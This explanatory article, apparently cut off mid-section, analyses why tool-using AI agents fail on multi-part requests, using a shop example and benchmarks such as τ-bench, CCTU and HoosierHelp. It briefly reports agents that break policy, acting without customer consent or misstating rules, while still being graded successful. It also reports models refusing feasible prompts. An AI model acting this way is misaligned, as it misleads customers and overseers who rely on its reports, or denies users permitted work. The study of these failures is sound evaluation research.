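# How tool-using AI agents fail on compound requests, and how to make them more reliable before release

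## What a compound request is and how an agent carries it out

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by calling software functions and reading what they return. For example, an agent that handles a shop's customer service can look up an order, change its address or cancel it, each through a function the shop's programmers wrote. A tool call is one use of a function, together with its arguments (the values the agent fills in, such as an order number).

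A compound request is a user request that asks for several actions and sets constraints on them, such as the order of the actions or a spending limit. A requirement is any action or constraint that the agent must satisfy to fulfill the request. Each requirement is one more chance to fail, and a half-finished job can leave the user worse off than no attempt at all, for example if the agent orders the right jacket but ships it to the wrong address.

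### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A program around it, usually called a harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs the same basic loop as other agents.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools (each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes) and the user's message. If the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead of calling a tool. The loop then ends, and the user can reply.

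Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, put the same thing formally. At every step the model chooses one action from the set

(D × U) ∪ {Finish(y)}

where D is the stock of tools, U the possible arguments, and Finish(y) means stopping with the answer y. Running tool d with arguments u in state s gives back some feedback f and a new state s′. The recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls and their results is the trace. The condition of the databases, files and accounts after the agent stops is the end state.

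At each step, the model can call a tool or finish. In the basic loop, only the model decides when to stop, and no other component checks the work against the request. There is also no plan unless the model writes one. Codex has a tool for writing and updating a plan, but an agent can also work without one, choosing each call from the text so far.

### A request to a shop

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop: "Please send my order to my new address, and swap the jacket in it for a green one, $80 at most. Cancel my other order and put the refund on my gift card. Once all that is done, email me a summary." The message contains four actions and three constraints. The shop's rules add a fourth constraint, which brings the total to eight requirements. The address has to be changed before the jacket is swapped, because swapping an item closes the order to address changes.

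| Requirement | Type | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Change the delivery address of the first order | Action | Customer |
| Swap the jacket in it for a green one | Action | Customer |
| Cancel the second order | Action | Customer |
| Email a summary | Action | Customer |
| Address change before swap | Constraint | The shop's rules and software |
| Green jacket costs at most $80 | Constraint | Customer |
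| Refund goes to the gift card | Constraint | Customer |
| Email comes last | Constraint | Customer |

The shop closely resembles the simulated retailer in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). *τ-bench* tests agents in a shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders, where a second language model plays the customer. Under the shop's written policy, the agent can modify the items of a pending order once, and after that it can neither modify nor cancel the order. The example here departs from *τ-bench* by adding an email function and by letting the customer choose a gift card as the refund for a cancelled order. In *τ-bench*, the refund goes to the original payment method.

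A competent agent starts by reading. It finds the customer's account, checks that both orders are still pending, and searches the catalogue for a green version of the jacket and its price. These look-ups change nothing in the shop's databases, so their order is mostly free. The four actions are another matter:

```
change address ───> swap jacket ───┐
                                   ├───> email summary
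cancel second order ───────────────┘
```

An arrow means that the action on its left must finish before the one on its right starts. Without any arrows, four actions have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Putting the email last leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders for the other three actions, and in half of those the address change precedes the swap. Three valid orders remain:

- address, swap, cancel, email
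- address, cancel, swap, email
- cancel, address, swap, email

An agent that chose the sequence of actions at random would be right one time in eight. Agents do better than chance, and this customer happens to mention the actions in a valid sequence. But if the message had begun "swap the jacket for a green one, oh, and I've moved", an agent that worked through it from left to right would have locked the old address into the order.

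*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces runs much like this. In one, the agent cancels two orders, changes the address on a third and then swaps items in it, which is the last order on the list above. In another, the customer wants a new address on a laptop order and a different laptop in it. MUA-RL-8B, a small publicly released agent model, edits the laptop first. The order's status changes to "pending (item modified)", and the shop's software rejects the address update. The agent then tries to cancel the order, and the software rejects that too. Finally, it changes the address in the customer's profile, but the address on the order is still in Houston instead of New York. The laptop edit that caused these problems was a valid call when the agent made it. Hu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

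### Where constraints come from

The customer's own constraints are the easiest to find because they are in the request. Some apply to a single action, such as the $80 limit on the swap. Others apply to the whole job. "Ask me before you delete anything" is a side constraint, which is a lasting user instruction on how the work may be done. It also covers steps the user never thought of.

Company policy adds constraints that the customer may not know about. In the τ-bench shop, the agent must verify the customer's identity, even when the customer supplies a user ID. It must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. It may serve only one customer per conversation. The count of eight excludes such rules, which a real shop would add.

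The software enforces only some of these rules. In τ-bench, an agent that tries to charge a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error. The benchmark's airline also has strict rules on who may cancel a ticket, but its policy states that the booking software does not check them, so an agent that cancels an ineligible ticket gets no error. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, deliberately lets agents call operations that are wrong under its policy.

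The third source is the tools themselves. A useful way to write down what a tool demands and does is the contract, a list of the conditions that must hold before a call and the effects that follow it. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces the idea to classical planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. For the shop, two contracts are enough:

- *Change address* needs an order with the status "pending", and leaves the status as it was.
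- *Swap item* needs an order with the status "pending", and changes the status to "pending (item modified)".

The first arrow in the graph follows from these two lines. The swap removes the condition that the address change depends on, so anyone who can read both contracts can work out the order without a separate rule. This works only if someone has written the contracts. *Contract2Tool* points out that methods relying on contracts usually assume they exist, and it aims to learn them from evidence of how tools behave. The τ-bench policy states the rule on item changes and adds an emphatic reminder to collect all the changes first. Without that policy, an agent whose tool description listed only the arguments would learn of the rule from an error message.

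How much that error message helps depends on the kind of ordering constraint (a rule that one action must come before or after another). *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of constraint on tool use, includes sequential dependencies between calls. When an agent calls a tool too early, the software rejects the call and lists the tools that must run first. The agent can then go back and complete the missing prerequisite (an action or check that must happen before another action is allowed or can work). In the shop example, the address change comes too late. The error message is accurate but doesn't help, because the agent has no function that reopens the order.

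"Email last" produces no error at all. The email function works at any moment, and only the customer's sentence says when to use it.

### Two ways to grade a run

Testers can judge a run by its final state or by the calls the agent made. End-state grading compares the databases after the run with a target. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) counts a task as solved if the world ends up equivalent to the state that a reference sequence of calls would have produced. Trace grading examines the recorded calls. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) uses a flight booking to show why the difference matters. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

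In 12 of the 24 possible sequences of actions, the agent makes the swap before changing the address, so the old address stays on the order and end-state grading correctly fails the run. The other 12 sequences all leave the shop's databases in the same state, and end-state grading passes them all if it checks the email's text but ignores when it was sent. Only 3 of those 12 are valid. In the other 9, the agent emails the summary before finishing the work, and may announce a refund that the shop has not yet made. End-state grading therefore detects when the address change comes too late, because the final data is wrong, but not when the email is sent too early.

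It also doesn't check whether the agent had permission to act. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent in τ-bench could return an item without the customer's explicit consent, against the policy, and still earn full marks. To estimate how often agents break policy in this way, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, four times per task, and had GPT-5 judge the full transcripts against the policy. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes contained a violation, such as an action against the rules or a false statement about them. The exact figures deserve some caution because the judge was a language model and one of the three being tested, though Cao and colleagues also analysed 131 cases by hand.

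Some violations are also much more serious than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) applied an automatic rule checker to runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench. In 128 of 140 traces from Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The protocol forbids this, but hardly anyone would mind. In 11 instances, an agent did arithmetic without the required calculator, which is risky even if the results were correct.

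End-state grading can also mark good work as a failure. If the shop sells two green jackets under $80, two end states are correct, and a grader with a single target rejects one of them. Yao and colleagues rewrote each task until only one outcome was possible, using repeated trial runs to look for remaining ambiguity. Careful task-writing doesn't always prevent the problem. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

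The crudest form of trace grading compares the agent's calls with one reference sequence. If the reference is address, swap, cancel, email, a run in either of the other two valid orders fails. *DynSTEER* (2026) names this reliance on a single path as a main weakness of existing trace evaluators. The look-ups add more valid orders, since independent read-only calls can come in any order. *EnvFactory* (2026) adds that even a parameter such as the maximum number of search results can vary between equally good runs.

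Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. For compound requests, grading only the output would miss requirements such as "email last" and "ask first", which exist only in the path. It works better to check the trace for the particular requirement, such as whether the email followed the other three actions, without prescribing the other steps. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent checks the end state for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and the trace for an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation message.

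*EnvFactory* also combines the two, as a reward for training agents:

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

Here R_traj measures the match with a reference sequence of calls, R_state measures the match with the correct final databases, and P_length penalises needlessly long runs; α and γ set the weights. A weighted sum is reasonable for training, where partial credit gives the model something to learn from. It is a poor way to judge whether the customer got what they asked for, because a close match with the reference calls can partly offset a wrong address. Cao and colleagues instead disqualify any run with a serious violation, whatever its other scores.

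Trace checks also miss some failures. An ordinary check confirms that the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, but not that it told the customer the truth. For example, the agent can send the summary email last and to the right person, but state the wrong refund amount. A trace contains only what the tools returned, so it can miss later failures. If the cancellation function returns "accepted" and the shop's systems then drop the job, the trace looks fine, but the second order still ships.

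### From single calls to long chains

Research on tool use began with much smaller problems. Toolformer (2023) showed that a language model could learn when to call a calculator or a search engine. ReAct, from the same period, had a model repeatedly reason in writing, act and read the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, finds that most agents are still built on this loop. The first benchmarks mainly tested whether a model picked the right function and filled in the right arguments. Later ones added calls that use the results of other calls, and then whole conversations backed by a changing database. τ-bench belongs to this last group, and Yao and colleagues already listed "partial resolution of compound requests" as a failure type in 2024.

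A model that does well on the older tests may still do poorly on the newer ones. Hu and colleagues compared their own 8-billion-parameter model with one of the same size from the *EnvFactory* project. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which leans towards shorter exchanges, their model scored 78.6% and the *EnvFactory* model 77.6%. On τ²-bench, their model scored 74.2% and the *EnvFactory* model 26.7%. The comparison favours Hu and colleagues' model because they built its training data around multi-step tasks like those in τ²-bench.

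Frontier models are far stronger than these but still fail at some tasks. *E-Bench* (July 2026) tests 11 of them on tasks where the agent must find hidden information and combine several calls before it changes anything, and grades the resulting databases. The best model's success rate averaged 73.8% over three runs, but the share of tasks it solved all three times was below 60%.

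## Why the whole request fails more often than its parts

If failing one requirement makes failing another neither more nor less likely, an agent's chance of fulfilling the whole request is the product of its chances on each requirement:

P(all n requirements) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The shop request has eight requirements. An agent that meets each of them 95% of the time fulfills the whole request in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of runs, so about one customer in three doesn't get what they asked for. To reach 95% on the whole request, the agent needs 0.95^(1/8) ≈ 99.4% on each requirement, so its failure rate per requirement has to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

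| Success on each requirement | 4 requirements | 8 requirements | 16 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

### When failures are linked

Failures are rarely independent in practice. If eight parts each succeed 95% of the time and we don't assume independence, the success rate for the whole request can be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It is 95% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 60% if no run has more than one failure, because then 8 × 5% = 40% of runs fail. The product rule, which assumes independence, gives 66%, close to the bottom of this range, because rare independent failures seldom occur in the same run.

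Suppose the agent opens the wrong customer's account in 4% of runs and then fails all eight requirements. If it still averages 95% on each requirement, it must meet each one about 99% of the time in the other runs. It then fulfills the whole request in 0.96 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 88% of runs. The rate per requirement is the same as before, but the failures are concentrated in fewer runs.

Requirements can also interfere with each other. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes models that stop calling tools when they also have to return their output in a fixed structure. The problem appears only when the model must do both, so a tester who checks tool calls and output format separately would miss it.

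### Rates measured alone and rates measured together

To use the product rule, a tester needs rates from runs where the model must meet all the requirements at once. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) shows how much this matters. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, combines 216 writing tasks with one to ten instructions each, such as a word count, a ban on commas or a set number of bullet points. The instructions never contradict each other, and a program checks each one.

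Harada and colleagues tried two ways of predicting how often a model follows all ten instructions. They first multiplied the success rates measured when each instruction was given alone, and the prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points across six models. The error fell to 2 points when they used the success rate for each instruction measured with all ten present.

The averages for single models show the same pattern:

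| Model | Success with one instruction | Success on each of ten | That rate to the tenth power | Success on all ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 25% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |

Adding instructions therefore lowers GPT-4o's success in two ways. It has more chances to fail, so even at its original 94% success rate per instruction, it would follow all ten only 54% of the time. It also follows each instruction less often when given more of them, which reduces the result to 21%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but testers who measure an agent's skills one by one and multiply the success rates will probably still overestimate how often it completes the whole request.

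A single bad interaction between instructions can make the whole request fail. In a companion benchmark for code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when five other rules also applied. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. GPT-4o did much worse than both on the writing tasks, but it met all six style rules in 68% of its programs, compared with 13% for Gemini and 1% for Claude.

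### Up to twelve constraints on one text

Vasileva (2026) ran a larger test on newer models in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. In her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, models write a short text under 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. In one example, they must write an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" or any word longer than eight letters, and include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs ran 369,753 checks on the output of 15 models.

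With k constraints in the prompt, the average success rate on each one closely follows

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so every added constraint lowers the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it then predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time, but they met all eight in only 5.7% of responses.

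Applying the product rule to an average rate would be right only if all models were equally good and all constraints equally hard. Doing so here makes the rule seem to fail badly, since the measured rate of 40.7% to the eighth power is about 0.08%, some seventy times lower than 5.7%. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them, and 0.802⁸ is about 17%. Llama 4 Maverick, in the middle of the field, met 42.7%, and 0.427⁸ is about 0.1%. Taking the eighth power for each model and then averaging gives 1.5%, nearly all of it from GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus.

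Differences between constraints raise the figure further. Models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but avoided repeating any word only 28% of the time, so a prompt with eight easy constraints has a far better chance than the average suggests. Failures on different constraints were also slightly correlated. The mean correlation between two constraints was only 0.067 (1 would mean that they always fail together), but eight constraints form 28 pairs, so these small correlations add up. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both an exact sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter.

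Vasileva concludes that failures mostly accumulate and that constraints seldom interfere with each other. This conclusion applies to compatible constraints, because her software filtered out combinations that no text could satisfy. With twelve constraints, it rejected about 98% of the combinations it drew.

The strongest models did much better than the average. GPT-5.5's rate of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus's at six and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at four. The other 12 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Across all the prompts that were possible to satisfy, GPT-5.2 met every constraint 18.8% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 23.2% and GPT-5.5 64.2%. Because results differ so much between versions, an average over 15 models is a poor guide to any particular agent.

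Some of the failures also come from the test conditions. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments), including any reasoning they wrote out. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often left out the tags that mark the final answer, so the program graded their whole output, including working notes. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about half of the failures on feasible prompts were refusals to answer.

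The type of constraint matters as well as the number. Success rates fell twice as fast for constraints on the structure of the text, such as an exact number of words or sentences, as for constraints on vocabulary. Vasileva's explanation is that a model can settle some constraints with one decision, such as including a given word, but must keep track of others throughout the text. Models often came close on the second kind; on "every word must be unique", for example, they earned 79% partial credit but fully complied only 28% of the time. By analogy, an agent in the shop can check the $80 limit with one comparison, but it must follow "ask me before you delete anything" at every step.

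### Requests that no one could fulfill

Real customers sometimes ask for the impossible, such as a green jacket for $80 or less when every green jacket costs more. Vasileva included 444 impossible prompts to see which constraint the models would give up. Some contain a direct contradiction, such as banning the letter "e" while requiring the word "telephone".

No response passed every check on any of the contradictory requests, as expected, since their constraints can't all be met. All 15 models were consistent in which constraint they broke. When a request required a word but banned one of its letters, they included the word in 73% to 100% of cases and followed the ban in at most 7%. When one constraint banned digits and another required numbers written in digits, they usually followed the ban. Adding two to six compatible constraints barely changed which of the conflicting constraints they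 followed.

An agent with similar habits would tend to break the same rule whenever two rules conflict, even if the customer would rather have given up the other. A refusal would be right in these cases, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro also refused many feasible prompts, so their refusals don't prove that a request is impossible.

### How steep the decline is

Measurements of how quickly models lose track of instructions vary widely. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 20 instructions at once, such as "output valid JSON" (a common data format) or "use at most 50 words". When given one instruction, all three models followed it about 96% of the time. When given 20, Claude followed 60% of them, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

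These figures are the share of instructions followed, so the rate of following all of them must be lower. At 20 instructions, that rate is zero because every set contains contradictions. Anand and Chattaraj drew instructions at random from a pool of 22 and kept contradictory combinations, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts either. The pool contains 15 contradictory pairs, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and leaving out two instructions can't remove them all. At least two instructions in every set of 20 must fail, so the share followed can't exceed 90%.

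Contradictions therefore explain part of the decline, but not most of it. Anand and Chattaraj also found that about 12% of the compatible pairs failed much more often than the product rule predicts. For example, Claude never managed to write both exactly five bullet points and a list of assumptions, though it did each reliably on its own. Anand and Chattaraj attribute the decline to such conflicts, but GPT-5-mini declined the most and had the fewest conflicting pairs. For that model, the gradual accumulation that Vasileva describes seems the better explanation.

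At the other extreme, *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, can handle 37 or 38 rules at once. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The rules cannot conflict, they are equally hard, and a program can determine the right answer at every position. Kutomanov defines capacity as the number of rules at which the model still gets 95% of the replacements right. Capacity drops to 18 or 19 rules when every word in the text needs replacing.

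A model with a capacity of 37 rules may be unable to satisfy 37 requirements in one request. Kutomanov's requests contained about 217 replacements on average, and at 95% accuracy a text with that many replacements would have around 11 errors.

| Work | Load | Share of instructions met | All met at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | 10 compatible instructions | 85% (GPT-4o), 98% (o3-mini, high effort) | 21%, 78% |
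| Vasileva | 8 compatible constraints | 41% (mean of 15 models) | 5.7% |
| Anand and Chattaraj | 20 instructions, some contradictory | 20% to 60% | Impossible |
| Kutomanov | 37–38 word replacements | 95% of replacements (GPT-4o mini) | Not part of the measure |

The results differ mostly because experimenters counted different things and used instructions of different difficulty. Kutomanov argues that constraints on a shared text can't measure a model's limit, since each new one also makes the writing task harder. That is a fair objection to using the number of constraints as a unit of load. But a customer's requirements often share an order, a budget or a message, so a test without any such links is less useful for predicting how an agent will handle them.

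Findings also differ on the shape of the curve. Vasileva's curve has a constant rate of loss, but it is an average over models. GPT-5.5 met a single constraint 98.4% of the time, but its success rate per constraint fell to 80.2% with eight constraints and 53.0% with twelve. With the constant rate of loss Vasileva fitted to it, the figure for twelve would have been about 73%. Anand and Chattaraj found that the decline also steepened for Claude and GPT-5-mini on questions asking for advice, but was almost straight on code. On IFScale, a benchmark reviewed by Kutomanov in which models must include up to 500 specified words, some models held steady and then dropped, while others declined from the start. A tester therefore can't reliably extrapolate from an agent's results on three requirements to its results on ten.

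### From writing to tool use

The same arithmetic applies to tool use, but the percentages from writing tasks do not. One of Vasileva's constraints required sentences whose word counts form a palindrome. Few customers want that, and ordinary requirements may be much easier for an agent. Vasileva estimates that real systems usually combine two to six main constraints. She also tested only constraints that apply side by side, not chains in which one step depends on another.

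Tool use also differs from writing in that error messages can help an agent recover, but some mistakes, like swapping the jacket too early, can't be undone. In *PAC-BENCH* (2026), where several agents work together under privacy rules, models with file tools often earned moderate partial scores, but none completed 20% of the tasks, and one failed call usually made the goal unreachable.

*CCTU* tests the combination of tools and constraints directly. Its 200 cases each include an average of seven of the 12 constraint types mentioned earlier. In one case, the model must find out whether a monument is older than the telephone. It has at most 20 rounds of interaction, may call the tool that identifies philosophers only once, must do so before looking up any historical figure, and must end its answer with a full stop. A program checks every step and, when the model breaks a constraint, shows it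 exactly which one.

None of the nine models solved more than 20% of the cases without breaking a constraint along the way. GPT-5.2 was best at 18.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 16.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.8%. If violations that the model later corrected are not counted, Claude reaches 34.2% and GPT-5.2 only 24.5%, because GPT-5.2 breaks fewer constraints but is worse at correcting its violations. The stricter figure matters when a violation can't be undone, such as sending an email, and the more lenient one when the agent can still fix it, such as by shortening an answer that is too long.

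The 12 types fall into four groups:

| Group | What it restricts | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Rounds of interaction, total tool calls, calls to a particular tool | Frequent violations, above all of the limit on total calls |
| Response | Length, format and required content of the final answer | Frequent violations, mostly of required content; many left uncorrected |
| Behavior | Order of calls, calls that must run together, number of simultaneous calls | Fewer violations, but many left uncorrected |
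| Toolset | Which tools and arguments exist, which arguments are required, and their types | Fewest violations and the best correction, though not perfect for every model |

The models were best at making well-formed calls, the skill that early tool benchmarks measured. They were worst at staying within call budgets, possibly because their training rewarded them for reaching the answer by trial and error. On required content, they tended to summarize the tool results and lose details the user had requested.

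The constraints only partly explain these low scores, because a case also fails if the model never finds the answer. Scores were lower when a case needed more look-ups. GPT-5.2 solved 24.7% of single-look-up cases without a violation, but only 10.0% of those with several chains of look-ups. Vasileva likens the 20% ceiling in *CCTU* to her own results with nine or more constraints, but the resemblance is loose because her models met all of those constraints less than 4% of the time.

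Agents also fail more often when they have more tools to choose from, even if the request stays the same. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), raising the number of available tools from 8 to 128 cut the success rate by 17.5 percentage points when the agent saw the full list, and by 12.3 points when software first selected a shorter list.

### Remedies aimed at the model

If the success rate on the whole request is roughly the product of the success rates on its requirements, the most direct remedy is to raise the rate on each requirement. Several methods try to do this without training a new model.

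Vasileva told three models to plan before writing and compared the results with those from a control prompt of the same length. Planning made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it. A longer output limit did help. Without a plan, it let DeepSeek V4 Pro handle five constraints instead of three before its success rate fell below half.

Built-in reasoning can help a model follow every instruction in a request. In ManyIFEval, o3-mini followed all ten instructions 53% of the time at low reasoning effort and 78% at high effort. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. In its written reasoning, R1 goes through the instructions one by one. But more reasoning doesn't always help when a model uses tools. In *CCTU*, Kimi K2.5 solved 10.7% of cases without a violation with thinking mode off and 7.7% with it on. With thinking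 on, it sometimes rewrote arguments that the prompt had already given correctly.

**Self-correction.** When Vasileva asked models to check and revise their own text, success at meeting all constraints rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the three models, and by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5. It did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus.

Models often fail to correct a violation even when a program identifies the exact mistake, as in *CCTU*. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correcting 65% of its violations, while every other model corrected less than 60% and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. In one case, Seed-2.0-Pro received feedback that it had to call certain tools at the same time. It reasoned that it had already called one of them and ignored the feedback.

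Retries can help much less than they would if attempts were independent. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, at least one of N attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. An agent with a 30% success rate would then succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. Vasileva gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts per prompt. At best, success rose by 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected if attempts were independent. The five attempts almost always produced different texts, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

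Although constraints within a single response fail nearly independently, repeated attempts at the same prompt are strongly correlated, so a model that fails once is more likely to fail again. This correlation also affects pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Retries also need a way to recognize the successful attempt, and they are safe only if failed attempts have no lasting effects, so a shop can't let an agent cancel five orders to find out which cancellation was right.

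**Rewriting the instructions.** Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn sets of instructions into ordered checklists, merging overlaps and stating which instruction takes priority in a conflict. For sets of 8 to 20 instructions, compliance (the share of instructions followed) rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not improve for Claude itself. In a smaller test of nine models, weaker models also tended to benefit more, except for the very weakest. Even with the rewrite, GPT-5-mini missed about two thirds of the instructions in the largest sets. The rewrite was compared only with unedited lists and mechanical variations of them, so a careful human author might do as well.

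Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt may be an easier fix. In an experiment by Mittal that Kutomanov reviews, this often restored the rate of meeting every requirement to between 90% and 100%, for prompts with up to five requirements.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task into single steps and chooses each one by a vote among several sampled answers. The test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Even at 99.99% accuracy per move, multiplying the probabilities of success across all the moves leaves practically no chance of a perfect run. MAKER finished without an error, even with the simpler of its voting rules, in which the first answer to receive three votes wins. Most steps needed few votes beyond those three.

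The gain from voting is easy to calculate if errors are independent. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong votes agree. The right answer then reaches three votes first with probability

p³ × (1 + 3(1 − p) + 6(1 − p)²)

because the wrong answer can collect zero, one or two votes before the right one gets its third. For p = 95%, this gives 99.9%. Eight requirements at that rate would all hold about 99% of the time, compared with 66% without voting.

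Few requests suit the method as well as this puzzle. Someone must be able to divide the task into small steps beforehand. Each step needs one correct answer, and software must be able to recognize when different samples agree on it. Sampling must have no side effects, so an agent could vote on which order to cancel but not on a cancellation it has already made. The errors must also be mostly random. If the model misreads the customer's sentence the same way each time, the wrong answer wins the vote, and Vasileva's retries suggest that repeated mistakes are common. The problem also appeared in MAKER, where a few steps took many more votes than the rest. The system flags suspicious responses to reduce such shared errors.

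In the shop, an agent could vote on whether a jacket costs at most $80, or on which of the customer's orders contains it. Voting is harder to apply to "email last" because that requirement concerns the whole sequence of actions. A program that blocks the email until the other actions are complete would remove the requirement from the product of success rates. If programs guaranteed four of the eight requirements, an agent that met each of the other four 95% of the time would fulfill 81% of requests instead of 66%. *ToolBottleneckBench* offers some support for making changes outside the model. Only two of the repairs it tested raised success more than switching to another configuration did, and neither worked by improving the model's behavior.

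## How agents misread or drop parts of a request

A program can hold back the summary email until the other actions are complete, but only if someone has recognized "email last" as a requirement. No step in the basic agent loop produces a list of requirements, so a misreading may not show until the agent has acted on it. Errors at this stage take several forms:

| Error | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
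| Dropped need | The agent never cancels the second order |
| Merged needs | The agent finds one order and applies every change to it |
| Condition on the wrong action | The agent treats $80 as the limit for the whole order |
| Missed implied requirement | The agent picks a green jacket in medium, though the old one was a large |

*FAMA* (2026), a framework for agents built on open-source models, also lists choosing the wrong action, such as processing a return when the customer meant an exchange. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) covers the last row of the table and tests agents on requirements that users expect but never state. For example, someone who turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want to receive calls from emergency contacts.

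### Two needs, one search

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that refer people to social services in Indiana. A language model plays the person seeking help. The agent asks about their needs, searches a database of 3,971 services and recommends one for each need. The search tool can filter by type of service, place, opening hours and a few other fields.

In one conversation, the user asked for help with public safety and food assistance. The agent, which ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, replied that it could help with both and asked for the user's location and preferences. The user gave a ZIP code and said that public safety help had to be available 24 hours a day and food assistance on Thursday between 5 and 6 p.m. The agent searched for public safety services with the right filters, recommended the police department and ended the conversation without ever searching for food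 assistance.

The user was clear and cooperative, and the agent understood the opening message well enough to offer help with both needs. However, it did not carry the second need over into its tool calls.

Merging the two needs into one search could also have failed. The tool applies the opening-hours filter to every result, so a combined search would find a food pantry only if it was open 24 hours, even though that condition applied only to the other service. The agent's instructions therefore require a separate search for each need unless the constraints are identical.

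Half of the benchmark's 240 conversations involve one need and half involve two. An agent succeeds if it recommends exactly the right services:

| Model | One need | Two needs | One-need rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 68% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 64% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64% | 59% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 58% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57% | 58% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64% | 50% | 41% |
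| GPT-OSS-120B | 59% | 32% | 35% |

If a model's chances of meeting each need were independent, its success rate for two needs would be about the square of its rate for one. Only GPT-OSS-120B did that badly, and four of the models did almost as well with two needs as with one. This is probably because most failures come from something that affects the whole conversation. For example, GPT-5.4 found the right services for 81% of straightforward users but only 19% of users who contradicted themselves.

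Agents often found the right service even though their search filters were wrong. GPT-5.4 was the best at filling in the filters, but it got all of them right in only 39% of conversations. Some errors came from adding requirements the user hadn't given. When a user in Brazil, Indiana, asked for housing help and told the agent to hurry, GPT-4.1-mini searched for services open at noon on Monday and added a county the user had never mentioned. It then recommended the wrong service.

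### Dropped needs and badly handled ones

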